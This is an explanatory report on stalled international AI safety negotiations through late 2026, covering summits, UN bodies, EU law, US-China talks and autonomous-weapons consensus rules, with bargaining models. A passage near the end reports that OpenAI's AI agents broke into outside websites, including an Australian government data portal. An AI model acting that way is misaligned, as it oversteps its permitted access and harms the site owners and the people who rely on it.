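# Negotiating international AI safety standards when talks stall

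## What is being negotiated, and when have talks stalled?

In international negotiations on AI safety, governments and, increasingly, the companies that build AI try to agree on how to test, secure, limit and report on advanced systems. The negotiations began in earnest in November 2023, when the United Kingdom hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. By December 2026 they spanned summits, UN meetings, arms-control talks, EU lawmaking and company pledges, each with its own members and decision-making process, and most of the results were voluntary.

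A safety standard here means any agreed requirement for testing, securing, limiting or reporting on AI, whatever its legal form. A stall is a period in which talks continue, or could resume, but no party changes its position on the disputed points.

### Four kinds of safety standard

The legal form of a standard settles who has to say yes to it.

A treaty binds only the states that ratify it. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, has a convention on AI that covers human rights and non-discrimination. Switzerland signed it in 2025, according to Blick's *Albert Rösti pocht weiter auf minimale KI-Regulierungen* (2026). A state that stays out of such a treaty cannot stop others from joining.

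Domestic and EU laws must pass through a legislature. The EU's AI Act needed approval from both the European Parliament and the Council, where member governments vote. The Council decides by qualified majority (at least 55% of member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population), so one government alone cannot stop a law. A majority can also loosen a law. In 2026 the EU finalised its Digital Omnibus, which delayed the Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months, while the transparency rules took effect on 2 August (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*).

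Technical norms set out how to run a test or measure a risk. Engineers and officials write them in standards bodies, usually by consensus, and national members then approve the text. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, has a study group working on AI benchmarking. In Europe, CEN and CENELEC are writing norms that companies can use to show they comply with the AI Act. These norms ran late, which was one reason for the 16-month delay, so stalled technical work can hold up a law even after it has passed.

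A company pledge needs only the company's consent, and the company can usually withdraw it. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluate their models before release. Tanner and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI had made similar agreements in 2024. The White House accord, which six technology companies signed in September 2026, is also a company pledge.

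### The summits, from Bletchley to New Delhi

At Bletchley, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU endorsed a declaration that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, but it imposed no obligations. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish the levels of risk at which they would hold a model back.

The Paris summit of February 2025 broke the pattern of earlier summits. France called it the AI Action Summit and widened the agenda to investment, jobs and the environment. Axios' *The world pushes ahead on AI safety — with or without the U.S* quotes US Vice President JD Vance telling the delegates that the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". The United States and the United Kingdom then refused, for different reasons, to sign the closing statement, which about sixty other participants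 accepted. Vance had attacked excessive regulation, while the British government found the text vague on global governance and weak on national security, so it is hard to see which redraft would have won both signatures.

India hosted the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. Participants expected the declaration on Friday, but it came out late on Saturday, with US and Chinese endorsement (Fortune, 2026). Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that 86 countries and two international organisations had endorsed the declaration and that it contained no concrete commitments. By 24 February, 91 countries and global organisations had endorsed it, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

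The declaration's wording helps to explain why so many signed it. The draft of 10 February, which delegations received as the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never mentions "safety". Its passage on secure AI recognises "industry-led voluntary measures" and policy frameworks that "enable innovation". Elsewhere the signatories mostly "take note" of projects that others may join. In the adopted text, on the website of the Embassy of India in Belgrade, they still "take note" of a charter on access to AI resources, which the text describes as voluntary and non-binding.

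The United States refused to endorse a summit text in 2025 but endorsed the New Delhi text in 2026. The second decision is poor evidence that it would accept a safety standard, because the New Delhi text included no commitments for the United States.

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. It wants a joint declaration there, which the United Arab Emirates would develop further as host in 2028, Blick reports. The minister in charge, Albert Rösti, favours minimal regulation. Members of all six groups in the Swiss parliament have instead asked the government for an explicit goal and verifiable results, according to Swissinfo's *Schweiz soll Risiken bei KI-Gipfel 2027 in Genf ins Zentrum stellen*. Invitations will go mainly to the ministers responsible for AI, whereas earlier summits invited heads of state and government.

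### The UN Dialogue and scientific panel

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution adopted without a vote on 26 August, created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. The dialogue is an annual meeting of up to two days, open to all 193 member states as well as companies, researchers and civil society.

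Its terms made that fairly easy. Both bodies exclude military AI. The panel's annual report must be relevant to policy but "non-prescriptive". The two co-chairs of each Dialogue draft its closing summary, so no government has to agree to the contents.

The agreement lasted about a month. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies "to assert centralized control and global governance of AI", Axios reported. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, the United States requested a recorded vote and called the two bodies an overreach of the UN's mandate. It lost by 117 votes to 2, with Paraguay on its side and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*.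 Under a consensus rule, where a decision passes only if no participant formally objects, the American objection would have blocked the appointments.

The first Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, with more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. Tanner and colleagues write that in the consultations beforehand, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first (the computing power, skills and institutions that poorer countries lack), while most other groups put safety first. Many governments therefore came to discuss capacity-building or economic growth rather than safety standards.

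The co-chairs published their summary on 8 September. It is 18 pages long, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN's office for digital technologies (UN ODET), lists the four areas where the co-chairs saw views converging: AI's promise for development, the divides in computing power and skills, the protection of human rights and of children, and the need for cooperation. None of these is a requirement to test, limit or report on anything. The co-chairs also acknowledged that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", as quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

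The second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, has a harder task because it is the first time the process requires governments themselves to agree on something. Its co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must consult governments to "agree on common understandings" about priorities. These understandings will feed into a September 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that led to both bodies.

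### The main forums in December 2026

Several other forums run alongside the summits and the UN. Government institutes that test AI models have formed an international network. Parties to a UN weapons convention discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two countries agreed in September 2026 to open a dialogue, with a first meeting by November. Their presidents later reached an oral understanding on human control of military decisions, which does not appear in any written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

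| Forum | Who takes part | How it decides | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | Governments and organisations that the host invites | No vote; each participant endorses the text or declines | New Delhi Declaration, February 2026: non-binding, 91 endorsements (IANS) |
| UN Global Dialogue | All 193 UN member states, with companies and civil society | Co-chairs write a summary; governments must agree on "common understandings" in the second round | Summary of September 2026; next session May 2027 |
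| UN scientific panel | 40 experts in a personal capacity | The General Assembly appoints the members, by majority if there is a vote | Preliminary report, July 2026, without policy recommendations |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Testing institutes of about ten governments and the EU | Agreement among the members; no power over companies | Joint tests and shared methods |
| US-China dialogue | Two governments | Both must agree | Oral understanding on military AI, late 2026 |
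| Arms-control talks in Geneva | Parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | Consensus | Draft elements of a text on autonomous weapons |
| EU bodies | Commission, Parliament, 27 member governments | Majority in Parliament, qualified majority in the Council | Digital Omnibus, 2026: high-risk duties 16 months later |
| Agreements among companies | Frontier companies, sometimes with a government | Each company signs for itself | White House accord, September 2026 |

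### No-deal outcomes and the range of possible agreement

A government compares any draft with its no-deal outcome, which is what it gets without an agreement. (Negotiation textbooks call this its BATNA, or "best alternative to a negotiated agreement".) It accepts only terms it prefers to that outcome. The range of possible agreement is the set of terms that every necessary party prefers to its own no-deal outcome.

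In an invented example, two countries negotiate over *d*, the number of days a company must hold back a new model for testing. Country A is home to most of the companies. It gains 80 points from a common rule, because its companies would otherwise face different national rules, but loses 2 points for each day of delay, so its net gain is 80 − 2*d*. Country B gains 3 points from each day of testing but loses 75 points setting up an institute, so its net gain is 3*d* − 75. Both get zero without a deal, so A can accept anything below 40 days and B anything above 25.

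An agreement at 30 days gives A 20 points and B 15, so both should sign. They may still fail to, because each extra day takes 2 points from A and gives B 3. A insists on 26 days and B on 39, and months pass without an agreement.

If A persuades its companies to give its own agencies early access to new models, and this arrangement is worth 40 points to A but would end under a common rule, A's no-deal outcome rises from 0 to 40. A now needs 80 − 2*d* to exceed 40, which means fewer than 20 days, while B still needs more than 25. No number of days suits both, so more meetings about that number alone would achieve nothing. New terms could make a deal possible. At 45 days, A loses 10 and B gains 60, but if B also transfers 55 points of value to A, A ends up with 45 and B with 5.

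Real governments do improve their no-deal outcomes in this way. A US executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework under which developers give the federal government up to 30 days of access to certain models before release, and it expressly rules out mandatory licensing. Rival groups of countries may have a similar effect, since a government that dislikes one text can look for another it prefers. Tanner and colleagues report that, in the summer of 2026, the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement in favour of a pro-growth approach to AI, while 29 countries signed the agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization.

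### Stalls, collapses and deals that do not exist

Talks have stalled when there are terms that everyone who has to agree could accept, but the parties have not found them or cannot choose among them. Talks collapse when a party walks out for good, or when the mandate (the formal instruction on what to negotiate and by when) runs out and nobody renews it. Talks sometimes also go on for years although no terms would suit everyone who has to agree. Deadlines, adjournments and expiring offers can help with a stall, but they cannot by themselves revive a forum that has lost its mandate or produce a deal when no acceptable terms exist.

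The summits continued despite the Paris refusals. The UN Dialogue could collapse because its mandate covers only one more session, and the General Assembly may decide its future during the September 2027 review.

It is much less clear whether the great powers are merely stalled. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), argues in effect that the range of acceptable terms for enforceable rules on frontier AI is empty. The United States can regulate its companies at home if it wants to, so it has no incentive to bind them by treaty. China cannot accept verification (checks by one party that another is keeping an agreement) if outsiders need access to confidential model weights and training processes. The paper therefore predicts little progress from better-designed summits, and rapid progress only once the consequences of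 inaction become too serious to ignore. That would probably take a crisis, much as it took the Chernobyl disaster to bring about international norms on nuclear safety. In terms of the example, a crisis would make the no-deal outcome worse for everyone, so both sides might accept terms they now reject.

The paper dates from March 2026, before Washington and Beijing agreed to their dialogue. It acknowledges that limited coordination is possible in narrow domains, and the dialogue and the oral understanding are consistent with that. Neither has any known means of verification, so they don't refute the paper's main argument.

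Outsiders can't easily tell a stall from an empty range, because negotiators have good reason to hide their limits. Country B in the example would say it needs 35 days. What a government accepts elsewhere can be a clue. The United States voted against the UN panel, yet its own CAISI has agreements with five companies to evaluate models before release. It seems to object to international control more than to testing. If so, an arrangement in which countries recognise each other's test results might be within range even though a treaty with a central regulator is not.

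## Why do talks between governments stall?

Talks can stall even when acceptable terms exist, because governments may hold out for better ones, fear that the other side will cheat, refuse the checks that would catch cheating, or fail to win approval at home. Researchers identified these causes mainly by studying trade and arms control. The talks between the United States and China are the most important AI case for testing them, but the public knows little about what the negotiators told each other.

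### Holding out for better terms

In a simple example with invented numbers, two governments both want companies to test powerful models before release, but each has written its own version of the testing standard. Each government gets 6 points if both countries adopt its version and 4 if both adopt the rival's, because its companies would then have to change their procedures. Until one gives way, there is no common standard, and each government loses 0.1 points a month as a result.

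A government that concedes today gets 4 points. If it waits another month it loses 0.1 points, but if its rival concedes in that time, it gets 6 points instead of 4. A 5% chance of gaining 2 points is worth 0.1, so the government should wait if its rival's chance of conceding that month is above 5%, and concede at once if it is below. At exactly 5%, the two choices are equally good. So if each government concedes at random, at a rate of 5% a month, neither can gain by behaving differently, which game theorists call a mixed equilibrium.

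The stall ends as soon as either government concedes, so their rates add up to 0.1 a month and the expected delay is 1 ÷ 0.1, or 10 months. If the payoffs are 7 and 3 instead, a rival's concession is worth 4 points, so a 2.5% monthly chance of one is enough to make waiting worthwhile. Each government then concedes at a rate of 0.025 a month, which doubles the expected delay to 20 months and raises the probability that the talks are still stalled after two years from 9% to 30%.

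The standard is worth 10 points to the two governments together in both versions, and only the gap between winning and losing has grown. The delay is also wasteful. With payoffs of 6 and 4, a government gets 5 points from the standard on average, but loses 1 point over ten months of waiting. That leaves 4 points, which it could have had on the first day by conceding.

In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, the political scientist James Fearon (1998) links stalled talks to how long a deal will bind. He argues that governments bargain harder over a long-lasting deal because whoever accepts the worse terms has to live with them for longer. Earlier scholars had argued that governments cooperate more easily when they expect to deal with each other for a long time, because a government that cheats then has more to lose. Fearon accepts this, but only for the period after an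 agreement is reached.

In the same example, the expected delay grows with the length of the agreement. Suppose the standard is worth 0.6 points a year to the government that wrote it and 0.4 to the other. Over ten years, it is worth 6 and 4 points, as before. Over twenty years, it is worth 12 and 8 (if later years count as much as early ones), so the gap is 4 points and the expected delay is 20 months. For a two-year trial, the gap would be only 0.4 points and the expected delay two months.

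Governments therefore have little reason to hold out over a text they don't expect to bind anyone, such as the New Delhi Declaration. Quick agreement on such a text is weak evidence of how long a binding one would take.

The ten months are not a forecast, since the same game has other equilibria in which one government concedes on the first day because both expect it to. The mixed equilibrium also implies, oddly, that the government under more pressure is less likely to be the one that gives in. If waiting becomes twice as harmful to one government, its rival has to concede twice as fast to keep it indifferent between waiting and conceding. This happens because the model assumes each government knows exactly how much waiting harms the other. Real governments don't, and they may sit through a long stall partly to show that waiting does them little harm. Fearon supports his argument with examples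 from trade and arms-control negotiations, which illustrate the mechanism but don't show how much of a delay it causes.

Negotiators often avoid the contest by finding a compromise worth 5 points to each. But some technical choices can't be split, and a compromise can become one more version to argue over. In a forum that decides by consensus, every participant can hold out in this way.

### Fear that the other side will cheat

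Each government also has to believe that the other will keep the agreement. Suppose two governments agree not to train any model above a certain size for three years. Each gets 3 points a month under the agreement and 1 without it. (These numbers are also invented.) If one secretly breaks the agreement while the other complies, the one that cheats gets 5 points a month and the other gets none. Once the other finds out, the agreement ends and both go back to 1.

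A government that honours the agreement for all 36 months gets 108 points. If it cheats from the start and its rival finds out after six months, it gets 30 points while it cheats and 30 afterwards, so it would have done better to comply. If the rival needs two years to find out, cheating brings 132 points, more than complying. The break-even detection time is 18 months, half the length of the deal. In a one-year deal it would be six months. A longer deal can therefore deter cheating even when detection is slower, so the long time horizon that delays an agreement also helps to enforce it.

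The calculation assumes that a government that cheats loses its advantage when the agreement ends. With AI that may be wrong, because a government that has secretly trained a stronger model keeps it. If the lead is still worth 4 points a month once the rival discovers it, a government caught after six months ends up with 150 points, more than it would get by complying, so the threat to end the agreement no longer deters cheating. Nobody knows how long such a lead would last, but a government that expects it to last has good reason not to sign, even if it would gladly accept a standard that everyone followed.

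### Checks that reveal secrets

Detecting violations quickly requires verification, which can itself be a reason to refuse an agreement. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this is the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring has to show one side enough to be sure that the other is complying, but not so much that the first side could use the information to attack or overtake the other. If one government needs to see more than the other can safely show, they can't agree, even though both would save money by building fewer weapons.

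Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, in the competition among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War. They calculate that these arms races account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries. In Iraq, UN inspectors looking for hidden weapons had to visit sites of the security services that protected Saddam Hussein, and what they learned there could also help the United States attack him. The 1972 limits on American and Soviet missile launchers were easier to check because satellites could count the silos without anyone entering them.

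Much depends on what an AI standard requires inspectors to examine. Large data centres are visible from outside, but what runs inside them is not. To check that a company has tested a model properly, an inspector may need the model itself or the records of its training. Anyone who copies the model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) has the product. The test records could also reveal which cyberattacks the model can carry out and how to bypass its safeguards. Wilkinson and colleagues expect China to refuse such access. Limits on computing power need less intrusive checks, but they too become harder to verify as computing power grows.

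A sealed device that reported only how much computing a data centre had used could ease the trade-off between verification and secrecy. Inspectors would need less access, so more governments could accept the check. But both sides would have to trust the device, including the side that didn't build it.

### Approval at home

*Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes international negotiation as a two-level game. Negotiators bargain with each other, and each also has to win approval at home, from a legislature or just from the ministries, parties and interest groups whose support the deal needs. Putnam calls the set of agreements that would win this approval a country's win-set, and a deal has to lie in both countries' win-sets.

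In the earlier example about testing delays, Country A could accept anything below 40 days and Country B anything above 25. If A's legislature will pass only a rule below 30 days, the range of possible agreement shrinks to between 25 and 30 days. A then gets better terms, since B gains nothing from a deal that A's legislature will reject. If the legislature insists on fewer than 22 days, no deal is possible. A smaller win-set, the range of deals that can win approval at home, thus strengthens a negotiator up to the point where it makes agreement impossible. This gives negotiators a reason to exaggerate the resistance they face at home, so the other side may doubt a real constraint and refuse to concede.

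A government can also reach a deal and then fail to get it approved. Putnam calls this involuntary defection, as distinct from voluntary defection, in which a government breaks its word because it benefits from doing so. In 1979 Jimmy Carter signed SALT II, a treaty limiting nuclear weapons, but after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan he asked the Senate to delay its vote, and the United States never ratified the treaty. A government that fears this outcome may hesitate to make concessions.

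American presidents can avoid the two-thirds Senate vote that treaties require by making an informal agreement. A later president can abandon such an agreement just as easily, which makes it less valuable to the other side but also, on Fearon's argument, easier to reach.

### The US-China talks, from Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024 but issued no joint statement. The US government said its delegation had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese government said its delegation had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. The two governments did not hold a second round while Joe Biden was president. In November 2024, however, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published that statement.

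The next known talks between delegations came 28 months after Geneva, on the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) called them the two countries' first AI dialogue, although the Geneva talks came first. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the teams, according to the Taiwanese news site UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. They discussed AI during trade consultations, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive.

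Donald Trump publicly rejected limits on AI, telling the UN General Assembly that week that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control AI". Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reports that on the day of the summit he said he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is" and that China took the same position. Xi instead called for a dialogue on risks, joint work against misuse and AI that stays under human control, according to The Korea Times' *Xi says US, China reach new trade arrangement during summit with Trump* (2026).

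The United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reported that the White House promised the next exchange would take place by November 2026. The Chinese foreign ministry described both measures in almost the same words, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The clearest difference between the two governments' accounts was what they called the technology. The White House reported an agreement to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but the ministry kept writing "AI".

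The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Two days later, a Chinese foreign-ministry spokesman said China was ready to continue the dialogue but wanted the UN to play the central role in governing AI (Xinhua, *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部*, 2026). Trump had just rejected that idea at the UN, so the dialogue let the two governments talk without settling which forum should write any rules.

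Neither government explained how the incident channel would work. Berkowitz pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it and what each side would have to tell the other. An investor quoted in The Straits Times asked whether a stolen model, a break-in by AI or a market crash would count, and who would answer at each end. By the Shenzhen meeting, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* described the arrangement only as an agreement in principle to explore a mechanism.

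### Chip controls and the Shenzhen meeting

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent set out what Washington hoped for. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This came closer to a safety standard than anything in the September texts. He added that neither side should have illusions about their differences.

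On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips through data centres in other countries, to stop them from renting computing power that they are not allowed to buy. Beijing threatened countermeasures the next day. Xi and Trump still met on 19 November, for about an hour, during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Stan (2026) reported in *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* that American officials had said beforehand that the talks would focus on carrying out the previous year's trade agreement.

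China's account is in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), which the Chinese government published on its website. The American account comes mostly from remarks to journalists. At the White House on 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The same day, Bessent told CNBC about an understanding on military AI, which AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported in detail.

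| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails | Agreement on "joint guardrails", without content or a timetable (KJZZ) | Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks; no mention of joint guardrails (Xinhua) |
| Military AI | Agreement that no major military operation should start without a human (AsiaOne) | Xi said that AI must always remain under human control; nothing specific to the military (Xinhua) |
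| Chip controls | Bessent defended the new limits (AsiaOne) | No mention in the account of the meeting (Xinhua); two ministries opposed the rules separately |
| Joint plans | Future guardrails "the two of us" would set (KJZZ) | An action plan for the relationship as a whole (Xinhua) |

Trump and Bessent spoke of agreements, while Xinhua reported what Xi had said about AI and mentioned no joint decision on it. The accounts don't contradict each other, but this was the second time in two months that Trump had credited Xi with a position that doesn't appear in Xi's published words. In September the position was that AI should be left alone, and in November it was that the two countries should set up guardrails. Xi may have agreed to the guardrails in private, but Beijing has not confirmed it.

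Trump told NBC that both leaders in the talks thought guardrails were a good thing, at least on a minimal basis. When the interviewer asked what "minimal" meant, he replied that they had not gone into definitions, according to HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ*.

The understanding on military AI is just as loose. Bessent once said that humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and another time that the rule covered major operations. These differ greatly because armed forces could use AI in thousands of small decisions a day. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that the governments still had to decide which operations counted as major and how much human participation was enough, and that neither had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons was narrower, but both governments had put it in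 writing.

### Did the promised exchange take place?

Whether the governments kept their promise of an exchange depends on what counts as one. The Korea Times suggested in September that the White House meant the leaders' own meeting in November. If so, the governments kept the promise at Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi discussed AI.

The two governments seem to have planned more, however. After Bessent's speech, UDN reported that both sides had confirmed another round of the AI dialogue for the 27th, apparently of November, and that their teams had been working on the agenda and list of participants. Setting a separate date after the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen suggests that the governments did not regard that meeting as the promised exchange. It is unclear whether the November round took place, and neither government is known to have published a result, a list of participants or a date for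 another session.

If the session did take place, the two governments still had much to decide. There was no public definition of an incident, no named office at either end of the channel and no deadline for a notification. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent had expected does not appear in either government's account of Shenzhen.

### Which causes fit the US-China talks?

The years between Geneva and Washington fit the definition of a stall, since the talks could have resumed and neither government publicly changed its position. The autumn of 2026 is harder to classify. Within eight weeks, Trump went from rejecting guardrails to announcing them, but nobody said what the guardrails would require.

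There is little sign so far of a contest over terms like the one in Fearon's model. Such a contest needs rival versions of a standard, and neither government has published one. The two sides agreed quickly on a dialogue and a channel, which commit them to very little. The stakes of any later talks on binding rules may already be rising. *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'*, an editorial in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, describes two rival groupings. Pax Silica, an American initiative on AI supply chains, has 26 signatories, and China's World AI Cooperation Organization has grown to 37 members. If each power expects its partners to adopt its own version of a standard, winning is worth more and losing is worth less, as in the change from 6 and 4 to 7 and 3. The groupings are not exclusive, however, since Kazakhstan belongs to both.

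A future holdout would most likely be over chips. China objected to American chip restrictions in Geneva in 2024 and again in November 2026, while Washington tightened them. Beijing could make easing them a condition of any safety standard, but it has not publicly done so, and Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting does not mention chips. The new controls strained the talks without stopping them. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quoted an expert who wanted the two countries to manage the dispute and did not suggest breaking off contact.

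There is only indirect evidence that the fear of cheating and the problem of secrets have held back these talks. Nothing the two governments have agreed on requires inspection. They exchange views in the dialogue, each reports what it chooses through the channel, and no outsider can check whether a human approved a military operation. We would expect this from Coe and Vaynman's argument. But a government that wanted no limits would choose the same items, and Trump said in September that he wanted none. We could tell the two explanations apart only if one government proposed a limit with inspections and the other accepted the limit but refused the inspections, and no such proposal is public.

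Even the incident channel could face a small version of the problem. In 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into outside websites, including an Australian government data portal. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, asked how Washington would convince Beijing that a similar break-in at a sensitive Chinese site was not a deliberate attack. A phone call might not be enough. The most convincing evidence would be the agents' records, but these would also reveal how the agents work and which security holes they had used.

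The evidence is clearest for the role of domestic politics, at least on the American side. KJZZ reported Trump's announcement of guardrails alongside a series of technology outages, which had led him to replace the White House's cyber director, and midterm elections in which voters of both parties opposed unlimited construction of data centres. None of the measures needed a Senate vote, so what Putnam calls formal ratification played no part, but informal ratification may have. The evidence for this is mostly the timing of these events. Another explanation is that Trump felt sure of the American lead. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times before the meeting that this confidence gave the president more room to approve talks. Chan still thought an arms-control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

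The same politics pushed chip policy the other way, towards fewer sales to China. Jensen Huang resigned as head of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, on 12 November over an affair with a woman suspected of spying for China. Beijing denies that she was a spy. KJZZ reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had favoured selling chips to China and that Bessent was more hawkish. After Shenzhen, Trump said that he wanted to sell China only older chips and could accept selling none. American negotiators may therefore have more freedom to discuss safety but less to offer chip sales, the concession that China would probably value most. Nothing comparable is known about disagreements inside the Chinese government, so the evidence for the domestic explanation comes only from the American side.

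The negotiators, Bessent and He, also handle trade, and their teams prepare the AI dialogue within the same process as the tariff talks. This makes it easier to trade concessions between the two fields, but it also exposes the AI dialogue to disputes unrelated to safety. The trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, and in November its extension was among the matters awaiting a fourth Trump-Xi meeting, due in Miami in mid-December.

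## What happens when every government can block a decision?

The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons work by consensus, so any of 128 states can block a decision. The talks began in 2014 and have produced several texts but no binding rule. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would need the consent of only those two governments.

### How the consensus rule works

Under consensus, the chair reads out a proposal, asks whether anyone objects and, if nobody does, declares it adopted without a vote. A government that dislikes the text can keep quiet and state its reservations afterwards, so consensus is a little easier to reach than unanimity, which requires everyone to say yes. But a single government can still block the proposal by objecting, and it doesn't have to give a reason.

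In a large forum, a text can easily fail even if each government rarely objects. If each of 128 governments had a 1% chance of objecting, independently of the others, the text's chance of passing would be 0.99¹²⁸, or 28%. At 5% each, it would pass about once in 700 attempts. In practice, governments watch each other, and one with mild doubts often keeps quiet if it would be the only objector, so the calculation underestimates how often routine texts pass. A text that even one government strongly opposes has no chance of passing, so chairs usually remove disputed wording before asking for objections.

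Suppose five governments are negotiating limits on a weapon, and each wants the strictest limit it can accept. On an invented scale from 0 to 10, government A can accept a strictness of up to 2, and the other four can accept up to 6, 7, 8 and 9. Under consensus, the strictest limit they can adopt is 2. If four votes out of five were enough, they could adopt a limit of 6. Talks under consensus can last for years because no government can be forced to accept a limit it opposes. A has good reason to stay because its veto keeps the limit at 2, and the others stay as long as they prefer 2 to nothing or hope that A will move.

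### Why powerful states insist on it

In the UN General Assembly each state has one vote, so the states with the most advanced weapons are easily outnumbered. The United States had already lost the vote there on the UN's AI panel. On 29 October 2026 the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, called for negotiations on autonomous weapons by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report based largely on the official documents.

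A government that dislikes a treaty could let the others write it and stay out, but it may still want a veto because a treaty affects outsiders too. If the United States stayed out of a weapons treaty, for example, other governments and campaigners would still judge American weapons by it, and allies that had joined might refuse to take part in operations that used those weapons. A veto lets a government stop the others from adopting a rule even for themselves.

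There is also a respectable argument for consensus. In 2024 the Japanese government told the UN that rules on autonomous weapons would be effective only if all the states concerned took part, including those with advanced technology. The October vote supports this view, since Russia and North Korea opposed the resolution and China abstained. As 日本時事新聞 points out, a treaty without them would bind Japan and leave its neighbours' weapons unregulated.

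### Thirteen years of mandates

The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its members add a protocol for each type of weapon, and each state decides which protocols to join. Once activated, lethal autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. They don't all use AI, but AI can make their behaviour harder to predict.

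The members have given their experts five main mandates on these weapons. The 2013 wording below comes from Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and the 2021 and 2023 wording comes from two official documents, UN (2022) and UN (2025). The description of the 2016 mandate is based on Digital Watch's *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems concludes first meeting*, and that of the 2026 mandate paraphrases the adopted text as 日本時事新聞 reports it.

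| Decided in | The experts' task | Years covered, with renewals |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | "to discuss the questions related to emerging technologies" | 2014–2016 |
| 2016 | To examine the technologies, in a formal expert group | 2017–2021 |
| 2021 | To "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" | 2022–2023 |
| 2023 | To "further consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" | 2024–2026 |
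| 2026 | To draw up, by consensus, an instrument whose nature remains open | 2027–2028 |

The experts' task has become more concrete with each mandate, from questions to measures, then to elements of an instrument and finally to the instrument itself. None of the five mandates requires them to negotiate a treaty. In December 2021 most states wanted a mandate to negotiate one, but a small group including the United Kingdom, the United States, India and Russia used the consensus rule to block it, according to UNA-UK, a British charity that supports the UN.

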